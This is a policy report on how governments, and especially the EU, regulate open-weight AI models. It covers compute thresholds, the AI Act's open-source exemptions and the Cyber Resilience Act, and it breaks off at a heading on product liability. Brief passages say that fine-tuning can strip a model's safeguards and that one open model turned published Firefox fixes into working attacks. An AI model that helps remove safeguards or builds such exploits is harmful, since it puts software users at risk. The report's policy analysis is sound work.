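# Government policy toward open-weight AI models

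## What open weights are and where governments can act

A trained AI language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models.

Governments have reasons to regulate open-weight models both more lightly and more strictly. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and publishing its weights makes it available to people who could never have paid for it, which is a reason for lighter rules. Publication is also permanent, which is a reason for stricter ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, says governments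 could impose special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or grant special exemptions, for instance from reporting duties. The choice depends largely on whom a government can still regulate after the weights are published.

### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

Most people use hosted models. The user types a request into an app, or a program sends it through an application programming interface (API), and the operator's servers run the model and return the answer. The weights never leave those servers. Some operators let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, but this also happens on the operator's servers. Researchers usually call such models closed.

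The press often calls downloadable models "open source", but most are not. In software, the term means that anyone can read the code, change it and pass it on. An AI model has more parts than a program (training data, training code and weights), and most developers publish only the weights. Users can then run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard, and found that none included the description of training data it requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Some models are fully open, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

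Licences also vary, and Meta attaches restrictive conditions to Llama. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) documents a move towards more permissive licences among Chinese developers. DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence in 2025. The licence can decide whether a developer qualifies for a legal exemption, and EU law has its own test of what counts as free and open-source. But the licence is a much weaker guide to what people will do with the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Chinese military users worked with Llama models despite an explicit ban in the licence, and concludes that access to the weights should concern regulators more than the legal terms.

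### What the developer loses on publication

The operator of a hosted model can log requests, close a customer's account, change the model for every user at once and shut it down. Governments rely on these powers. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn in June 2026 over security concerns. That worked because one company controlled the servers that held the weights.

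The developer of an open-weight model gives up all of these powers on the day of release. It does not see who runs the model or for what purpose, and it cannot refuse anyone. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies users already have. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models, concludes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that for models with dangerous capabilities, open release creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

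Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be built into its weights. Filtering harmful material out of the training data looks promising. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also note that nobody can yet reliably evaluate how well such defences withstand real attackers.

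Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, while a developer who wrongly holds them back can still publish them later. Holding them back also delays or prevents research and products, so the irreversibility of publication is a reason for caution with dangerous models but has little bearing on the thousands of weak ones.

### The chain from training to product

Few companies can train a leading model, and they are easy to find. At the training stage, a government can regulate the developer, its investors, and the suppliers of its chips and data centres. It can require notification, tests, or protection of the weights against theft. These powers are limited to its jurisdiction, so a US or EU training rule has little effect on a laboratory in Beijing that needs neither market. Once the weights are public, training rules still apply to the developer's next model but don't affect the one already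 released.

The release decision is the last point at which a single refusal can keep a model's weights from spreading. Bengio and colleagues mention two measures that apply at this stage: full access for outside auditors before publication, and staged release to progressively larger groups. Auditing an open-weight model is harder than auditing a hosted one, because auditors must also assess what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. After release, a government can still fine the developer, but the fine won't recover copies that others have downloaded.

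Developers usually publish weights on a hosting platform, mainly Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or the code-sharing site GitHub. These platforms are run by identifiable companies that can delete a model, and their terms of service can ban versions modified for harm. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual malicious users. It does not stop a determined one if anyone has saved a copy or posted it elsewhere. The number of models is also a problem. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face by July 2025.

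Once a model is available for download, a rule on its use would have to cover a very large number of people, most of whom regulators can't identify. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, no central data source fully tracks where open models run. A government can enforce a ban on a given model among its own agencies and contractors because it can inspect them. A general ban on possession would depend on voluntary compliance or on searching private computers.

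Governments can still see one group of users, the cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. These companies have the same powers as the operator of a hosted model, and a government can require them to know their customers or refuse certain requests. These requirements are limited because a customer can move to another provider, or to private hardware, and keep using the same model.

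Anyone who fine-tunes a model, whether a hospital adapting it for note-taking or a hobbyist with one graphics card, creates a derivative model and might be responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Holding only the original developer responsible would punish a company for acts it can neither see nor prevent. Shifting all responsibility to the modifier would exempt the most capable party, and modifiers who intend harm are the least likely to register with anyone.

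The last link in the chain is the company that builds the model into a product. It is identifiable, has customers and is usually within the government's jurisdiction, so consumer, medical and data-protection law can apply to it much as they would to any other seller. It also inherits the model's flaws and has to install fixes itself. But a criminal who runs a modified model at home sells no product, so governments have to rely on the police and criminal law, usually after the harm is done.

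### Compute thresholds

Many of the duties at the start of the chain apply only to models above a certain size, which legislators have mostly measured by the computation used in training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier law covers models above 10^26.

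A developer can calculate its total training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. It can also estimate the compute for the main training run by counting about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By this rule, a model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, so a very large model can take relatively little compute to train.

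Training compute is a practical measure for legislators. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so the law can impose duties before the model exists. Legislators don't need to agree on which dangerous abilities to test in order to set a compute threshold. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes compute estimates alongside its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

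| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

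Epoch AI marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Even so, Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4's score with roughly 1/86 of the training computation. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers GPT-4, now a weak model, but not the two Chinese open models, which score at least 20 points higher.

Part of the explanation is efficiency. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the Chinese preference for mixture-of-experts designs with US export controls on advanced chips, which left Chinese developers short of computing power. Controls meant to slow Chinese laboratories have thus encouraged the kind of model that a compute threshold misses. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, has a similar effect, because the smaller model benefits from computation used to train the other model that isn't counted in its own total. Bengio and colleagues report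 that improvements increasingly come after the main training run, from refining finished models and from letting them use more computing power while they answer. A statute can count the computation used for refining, but computation at the time of use falls outside any training total.

Open weights make this last problem worse, because anyone can keep improving the model after release with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A threshold that counts only the modifier's own FLOP will almost never apply, so the law has to specify whether a derivative model's total includes the compute used to train its parent. Compute is still a useful measure, since more computation in the main training run still produces better models. Özcan and colleagues accept that model size is an imperfect measure but still treat it as a reasonable proxy. A compute threshold works best as a first filter, followed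 by tests of actual ability.

### How far open models trail, and whose they are

Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This method is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when the open model had to have the higher score. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed laboratories do not always release their best work. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private testers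 may get degraded versions of the open models from outside providers, which would exaggerate the gap.

The lag also changes as new models are released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since the release of the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and UK AISI found four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). UK AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before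 similar abilities spread without the same safeguards, but few legislatures pass a law that quickly.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did more than any other release in 2026 to make the question more pressing. Moonshot announced the model on its Kimi blog in mid-July and promised full weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion. On 28 July the Chinese technology outlet 36氪 (2026), in *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放*, reported that the weights were out. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Business Standard reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

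At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle, so most users will reach the model through a cloud provider that a government can regulate. Governments lose this advantage as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

Chinese developers now lead the open part of the market, although each measure shows only a slice of it:

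- On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models there had open weights, and seven of the eight were Chinese.
- Among new derivative models, *The ATOM Report* puts the share built on Chinese models at 70% in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The share built on EU models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%.
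- In research, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts 44% of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family as using an open-weight one. Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use.

OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on private machines. They show what developers choose when switching is easy, which is only part of the AI market.

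### The benefits and risks that governments cite

The case for openness is partly economic and partly about independence. Local developers can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting without training their own, and a hospital or ministry can keep sensitive data on its own machines. Outside researchers can examine the model for flaws. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists responsible openness among the essentials for the Global South. The declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

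Governments also cite risks from open weights, including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The US government adds dependence on Chinese suppliers. There is evidence for the cyberattack risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

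How much of this to blame on open release depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools allow. This is a sensible test because banning one model achieves little if an equally capable one has already been downloaded thousands of times. But Bengio and colleagues point out that each release may add only a little more risk than the one before, so a regulator who judges every model against its predecessor can approve all of them and still allow a large increase in total risk.

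## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, relieves open-source developers of particular duties but contains no general exemption for open models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the relevant provisions as Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). Which one applies depends on what the developer publishes, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A file of weights is only a model, whereas a system is something people can use directly, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and usually contains a model.

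Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A developer can be a provider even if it charges nothing. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that a free upload to a public repository can put a model on the market if the upload is part of a commercial activity. The developer remains the provider when another company hosts the repository, so Hugging Face does not take on the duties of laboratories that upload models there.

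### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification or emotion recognition. It also applies to systems used for practices that Article 5 bans, and to systems subject to transparency duties under Article 50, such as marking AI-generated images, audio, video and text.

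These exceptions cover nearly every system on which the Act places a substantial duty. The exemption does help the provider of an open-source spam filter, but the Act would otherwise have required little of that provider beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. The provider of an open-source program that identifies people from camera footage is not exempt. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

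Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, so that the maker gets the technical information it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from this requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. On a literal reading, a laboratory whose open weights end up inside a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's maker, even if the two have never been in contact. A regulator might avoid this result by deciding that a public download is not a supply relationship. The question has no practical effect yet because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

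### What the exemption for models removes

For developers of open-weight models, the Act's important provisions cover general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. In its guidance, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute, so the rules also cover models trained with far less compute than the leading ones. The Commission's April 2025 draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The final threshold is indicative, because a large model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, while a smaller model with broad abilities can.

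Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of such a model has four main duties. For models under a free and open-source licence, Article 53(2) removes two of them, and Article 54(6) removes the requirement that non-EU companies appoint a representative in the Union. The table shows the result.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
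|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | no | yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU (non-EU providers) | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | yes | yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | no | yes |

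The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training and testing, the data and computing power used, and energy consumption. A provider gives it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, on request. The information for downstream companies covers the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, and the provider must make it available without being asked. The authorised representative is a contact in the Union whom the AI Office can address instead of the provider. Under Article 54, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why if it believes the provider is breaking the law.

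The legislators explain this split in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. Anyone can already inspect a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, so the legislators saw less need for separate disclosure. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the copyright policy and training summary are still required. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and the summary must follow an official template.

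The exemption relieves a qualifying developer of less work than the table suggests. The developer must still publish information about its model's architecture and usage, which overlaps with what it would otherwise have given downstream companies. It mainly avoids having to compile a detailed record of training and testing, maintain official files and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

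### What counts as free and open-source

To qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2), a model must have a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain these conditions in more detail. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

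To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let people access, use and modify the model, and distribute the original or their own versions. Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model without payment, although the developer may verify users' identity for security if it does not discriminate among them. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to obtain a separate licence.

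A licence can include some restrictions and still qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, it may require users to credit the developer or to distribute their versions on comparable terms. It may also let them sell modified versions under closed licences. Freshfields adds that developers can prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory. A developer can therefore forbid weapons work, for example, without losing the exemption.

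To qualify, the developer also has to publish enough for other people to use and change the model. That means the weights, a description of the architecture, documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and technical instructions for building it into a product. The EU's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires a fuller description of the training data.

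Article 53(2) does not mention money. The Commission nevertheless reads the exemption, in line with the Act's recitals, as excluding models that their developers monetise, and it defines the term broadly. By Freshfields' account, a developer loses the exemption if it:

- charges for the model, directly or indirectly;
- gives it free to academics but charges commercial users;
- makes users buy support or maintenance with it;
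- offers it only on a platform that charges for access or carries paid advertising;
- requires users' personal data for anything other than security.

A company that gives away the weights of a base model can still sell technical support, premium tools or a more advanced version without losing the exemption, as long as nobody has to buy them to use the free model. The test concerns how people obtain the model, so for-profit developers can qualify.

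### Why it ends at systemic risk

None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Systemic risks include threats to safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also lists loss of control over the model.

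Under the recital, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk. This makes sense because public weights can replace some private documentation, which also gives outsiders information about the model, but not an assessment of whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Publishing the weights also makes misuse harder to stop.

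A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will, which can be before training ends. In its notification, the provider may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones or otherwise poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that publishes weights before the Commission decides therefore takes a legal risk, and it cannot reverse the release if its argument is rejected.

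The extra duties are to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to record and report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties suit hosted models better than open ones. After publication, the developer of an open model will learn about incidents only from users, researchers or the press. Protection against theft has no purpose once anyone can download the weights, but it can matter for months before release, because the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its first large training run.

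### The Code of Practice and releases nobody can monitor

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission received it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, reportedly committed to the Code. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

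The Code's drafters acknowledged that a developer cannot properly monitor an open-weight model after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code therefore directs developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users about the risks. This is reasonable, since developers can still control those things. But the same legal duty gives weaker protection when the model is open, because any danger the developer missed in testing stays in circulation.

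The Code could have responded to this by requiring stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the degree of openness depends on how well the developer has demonstrated safety. Under the Act, the Commission could press for such evidence case by case when it judges whether a provider has reduced the risks enough, but providers have no fixed test to pass before publishing weights.

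### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the Commission did not want every hospital or hobbyist who does so to count as a provider. Under its guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes this is the case when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

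The model with 40 billion active parameters in the earlier compute example took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so someone who modifies it becomes a provider at a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, a hospital that fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of medical notes uses 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The hospital would have to do 5,000 times as much training to become a provider, and even then it would only have to document its own changes and new training data.

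A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold: one third of 10^25 FLOP if the model has systemic risk and one third of 10^23 if it does not. The second threshold can be strict. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 1.4 × 10^24. Without an estimate, it would be 3.3 × 10^22, about forty times lower, so published estimates of training compute have some legal value to companies that build on open models.

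The one-third compute threshold works well for ordinary adaptation but badly for deliberate misuse. Stripping the safeguards from a powerful model takes far less than one third of the compute used to train it. Because compute is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the model's systemic risk, but it says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Lowering the threshold would mostly add paperwork for people making harmless modifications.

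### Four releases

The following releases are invented, but each follows a pattern covered in the guidelines. The compute figures use the same formula and cover only the main training run, whereas the Act counts the cumulative total.

| Release | Terms | Training FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | MIT licence, free download, full documentation | 7.2 × 10^23 | exempt from documentation and representative duties |
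| B: 40 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | free, but companies with over 100 million users need a separate licence | 3.6 × 10^24 | no exemption |
| C: 40 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | open licence, but only paying subscribers can download | 3.6 × 10^24 | no exemption |
| D: 150 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | MIT licence, free download, full documentation | 1.8 × 10^25 | no exemption, plus systemic-risk duties |

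Release A was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so it is a general-purpose model, and it meets every condition of the open-source exemption. Its developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. A model with one billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP and would probably not be a general-purpose model, in which case its developer would have neither duty.

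Release B's licence gives almost everyone the same freedom as release A's. Its clause affects perhaps a few dozen companies, but because it removes one of the four rights, the licence does not qualify for the exemption. The developer therefore has to produce the full documentation for the AI Office and for downstream companies, and appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU. If it deletes the clause, the exemption applies.

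Release C has an open licence but fails the Commission's monetisation test. Its developer could keep most of its business by putting the weights on a free site and selling optional support or a better version to the same customers. It could no longer charge for the base model, which is the practice the test is meant to exclude.

Release D has the same licence as release A, but the licence doesn't exempt its developer from any duties. The developer has all the ordinary duties and the systemic-risk ones, and must notify the Commission. The duties increase abruptly at the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk. If release D had 80 billion active parameters instead of 150 billion, its main training run would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under that threshold. Its developer would then have only the same duties as the developer of release A, unless later refinement took the total over the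 threshold or the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026 and the Omnibus

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine for a missing training summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. A recall order could close a developer's download page but not remove users' copies, so for open models the fine has to work mainly as a deterrent.

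Two days before the fines became available, the European Commission opened a complaints channel for companies that build on general-purpose models (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These companies can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The channel is of limited use to them when the model is open and exempt, because its developer does not owe them documentation. They could still complain that the developer has no copyright policy or training summary, or that its licence does not qualify for the exemption.

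Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is still in its grace period, while Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had to comply immediately. Providers of older models do not need to retrain them or recover lost information about their training data if this is impossible or disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

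The 2026 reform of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the exemption for open-source models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, does not amend Article 2(12) or Articles 51 to 55. It restates Article 25(4) with the same exclusion of general-purpose models and makes breaches of that article subject to fines. It also postpones the high-risk rules for all developers, including open-source ones, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

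The Omnibus affects open-source developers through Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from the Article 5 bans. If a system was not built for this purpose, the ban covers it only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer of an open image generator must therefore build in safeguards, but does not automatically break the law when a determined user removes them. Legislators also wrote in the recitals that the duty to correct reported misuse depends on how the developer distributed the system, and gave open-source releases as an example.

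### Criticisms and replies

Open-source advocates object that the EU defines open source too narrowly. The French consultancy inno3 makes this objection to the Act's wording in *Open Source and AI*, and the licence and monetisation tests give it some support. A developer that gives its model to millions of people loses all relief because it wants to negotiate with a few giant competitors, as does a small company that funds its research by charging commercial users. The counterargument is that the exemption exists for models anyone can use and build on, and that developers who lose it only have to produce the documentation every closed provider already produces. This is persuasive for a laboratory that can spend hundreds of millions on training, but less so for a small company, for which the extra documentation and a representative are a real cost, and which might reasonably decide to keep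 its next model closed.

Others can fairly say that the exemption is too generous. A company that builds on an exempt model receives no tailored account of how the developer selected and tested the training data, although it may have legal duties of its own. The waiver of the requirement to appoint a representative in the EU is harder to justify. Public weights make documentation partly redundant, but they don't give the AI Office a contact in Europe, and Chinese laboratories now produce most of the leading open models. The Commission can still contact and fine these companies, but collecting a fine from one with no European assets would be difficult. However, a university or volunteer group outside Europe could not easily pay for a representative, and might block European downloads instead. A waiver limited to non-profit and small developers would have dealt with that problem while still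 requiring larger companies to appoint a representative.

The 10^25 threshold looks less reliable each year, now that Kimi K2.5 falls below it while the much less capable GPT-4 is above it. If Kimi K2.5's licence and publication terms qualify, its developer can claim the exemption, while an open model with GPT-4's capability and training compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate the stronger model as posing systemic risk and accept an objection from the weaker model's developer, and the Act requires it to adjust the threshold as technology changes.

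Even with better estimates of compute, the Commission could have trouble designating some dangerous open models as having systemic risk. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and open models usually trail those by some months. An open model could therefore become good enough at cyberattacks to cause serious harm while remaining behind the frontier, and its developer could argue that it does not have systemic risk. The Commission could instead rely on the model's impact, since wide distribution is one reason to consider a model dangerous. It is uncertain whether that argument would survive a challenge in the Court of Justice, and the weights would have been public for years by the time the court ruled.

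## Open-source exemptions in EU cybersecurity and product liability law

Besides the AI Act, a free model release can trigger two EU laws that apply to software in general, each with its own exemption for open source. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and the revised Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products. How both laws affect developers of open-weight models depends on whether they publish the weights as part of a commercial activity. It also depends on whether a file of weights counts as software, which neither law settles.

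### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to hardware and software that can exchange data with a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever supplies the product commercially under its own name. The manufacturer must assess the security risks, show that the product meets the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. It must also fix security flaws for as long as it expects people to use the product, normally at least five years.

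The European Commission approved guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that runs only on someone else's servers generally falls outside the Act. The Act can therefore be stricter on downloadable models than on hosted ones, unless the hosted model is a necessary part of a device and the device's manufacturer is responsible for the model.

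Free and open-source software must have public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The manufacturer's duties apply to such software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Under the guidance, that is the case if the publisher:

- charges for the software or some of its features;
- uses it to sell other things, as a free VPN app does when users can pay for extra servers;
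- requires personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability;
- collects donations that amount to a price, for instance by giving security updates only to donors.

The VPN and donor examples come from the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, published in March 2026. Sponsorship, ordinary donations and regular releases do not make software commercial. Neither does income that a non-profit spends entirely on its mission, so a non-profit whose free browser earns money from search engines can be exempt from the manufacturer's duties.

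Paid support is the hardest case. Recital 15 of the Act lists charging more than cost for technical support among the signs of commercial activity, but the Commission relies on recital 18, which protects free software that its makers do not monetise. Under the Commission's guidance, software stays non-commercial if anyone can download it and support is an optional, separate purchase. An edition sold with support included is a commercial product. The guidance is not binding, though national authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A company that earns most of its money from support still runs some risk that the Court of Justice will give recital 15 more weight.

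### Open-source software stewards

Companies build free software into their products even when its publisher sells nothing, so flaws in it can spread widely. The Act therefore places duties on open-source software stewards, though lighter ones than on manufacturers. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to particular free software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. It can be a foundation or a company, but not an individual. A company that offers paid and free versions of the same software is the manufacturer of the paid version and can be the steward of the free one.

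A steward must have a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on the help it gives. Under the March draft, a steward that supplies engineers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and one that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents. A steward that only organises events or manages the brand need not report either. According to the European Commission's page on the Act and open source, authorities cannot impose administrative fines on stewards.

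The steward category suits a continuously maintained program better than a model. A laboratory that keeps correcting its model and answering vulnerability reports would probably be a steward. One that uploads the weights and provides no sustained support may have no duties, so the laboratory that behaves better would have more obligations under the Act. Hosting platforms are mostly unaffected, since storing software in an open repository does not by itself make them distributors.

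### When the duties start

The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix.

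It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. The *FAQ item index* from Sorena, a compliance vendor, gives September 2026, because the steward rules refer to the reporting article that took effect then. But the steward rules do not apply until December 2027, so a steward could argue for the later date. The date matters little while stewards cannot be fined, but a manufacturer that builds an open model into a device already has to report attacks on it.

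### The Product Liability Directive

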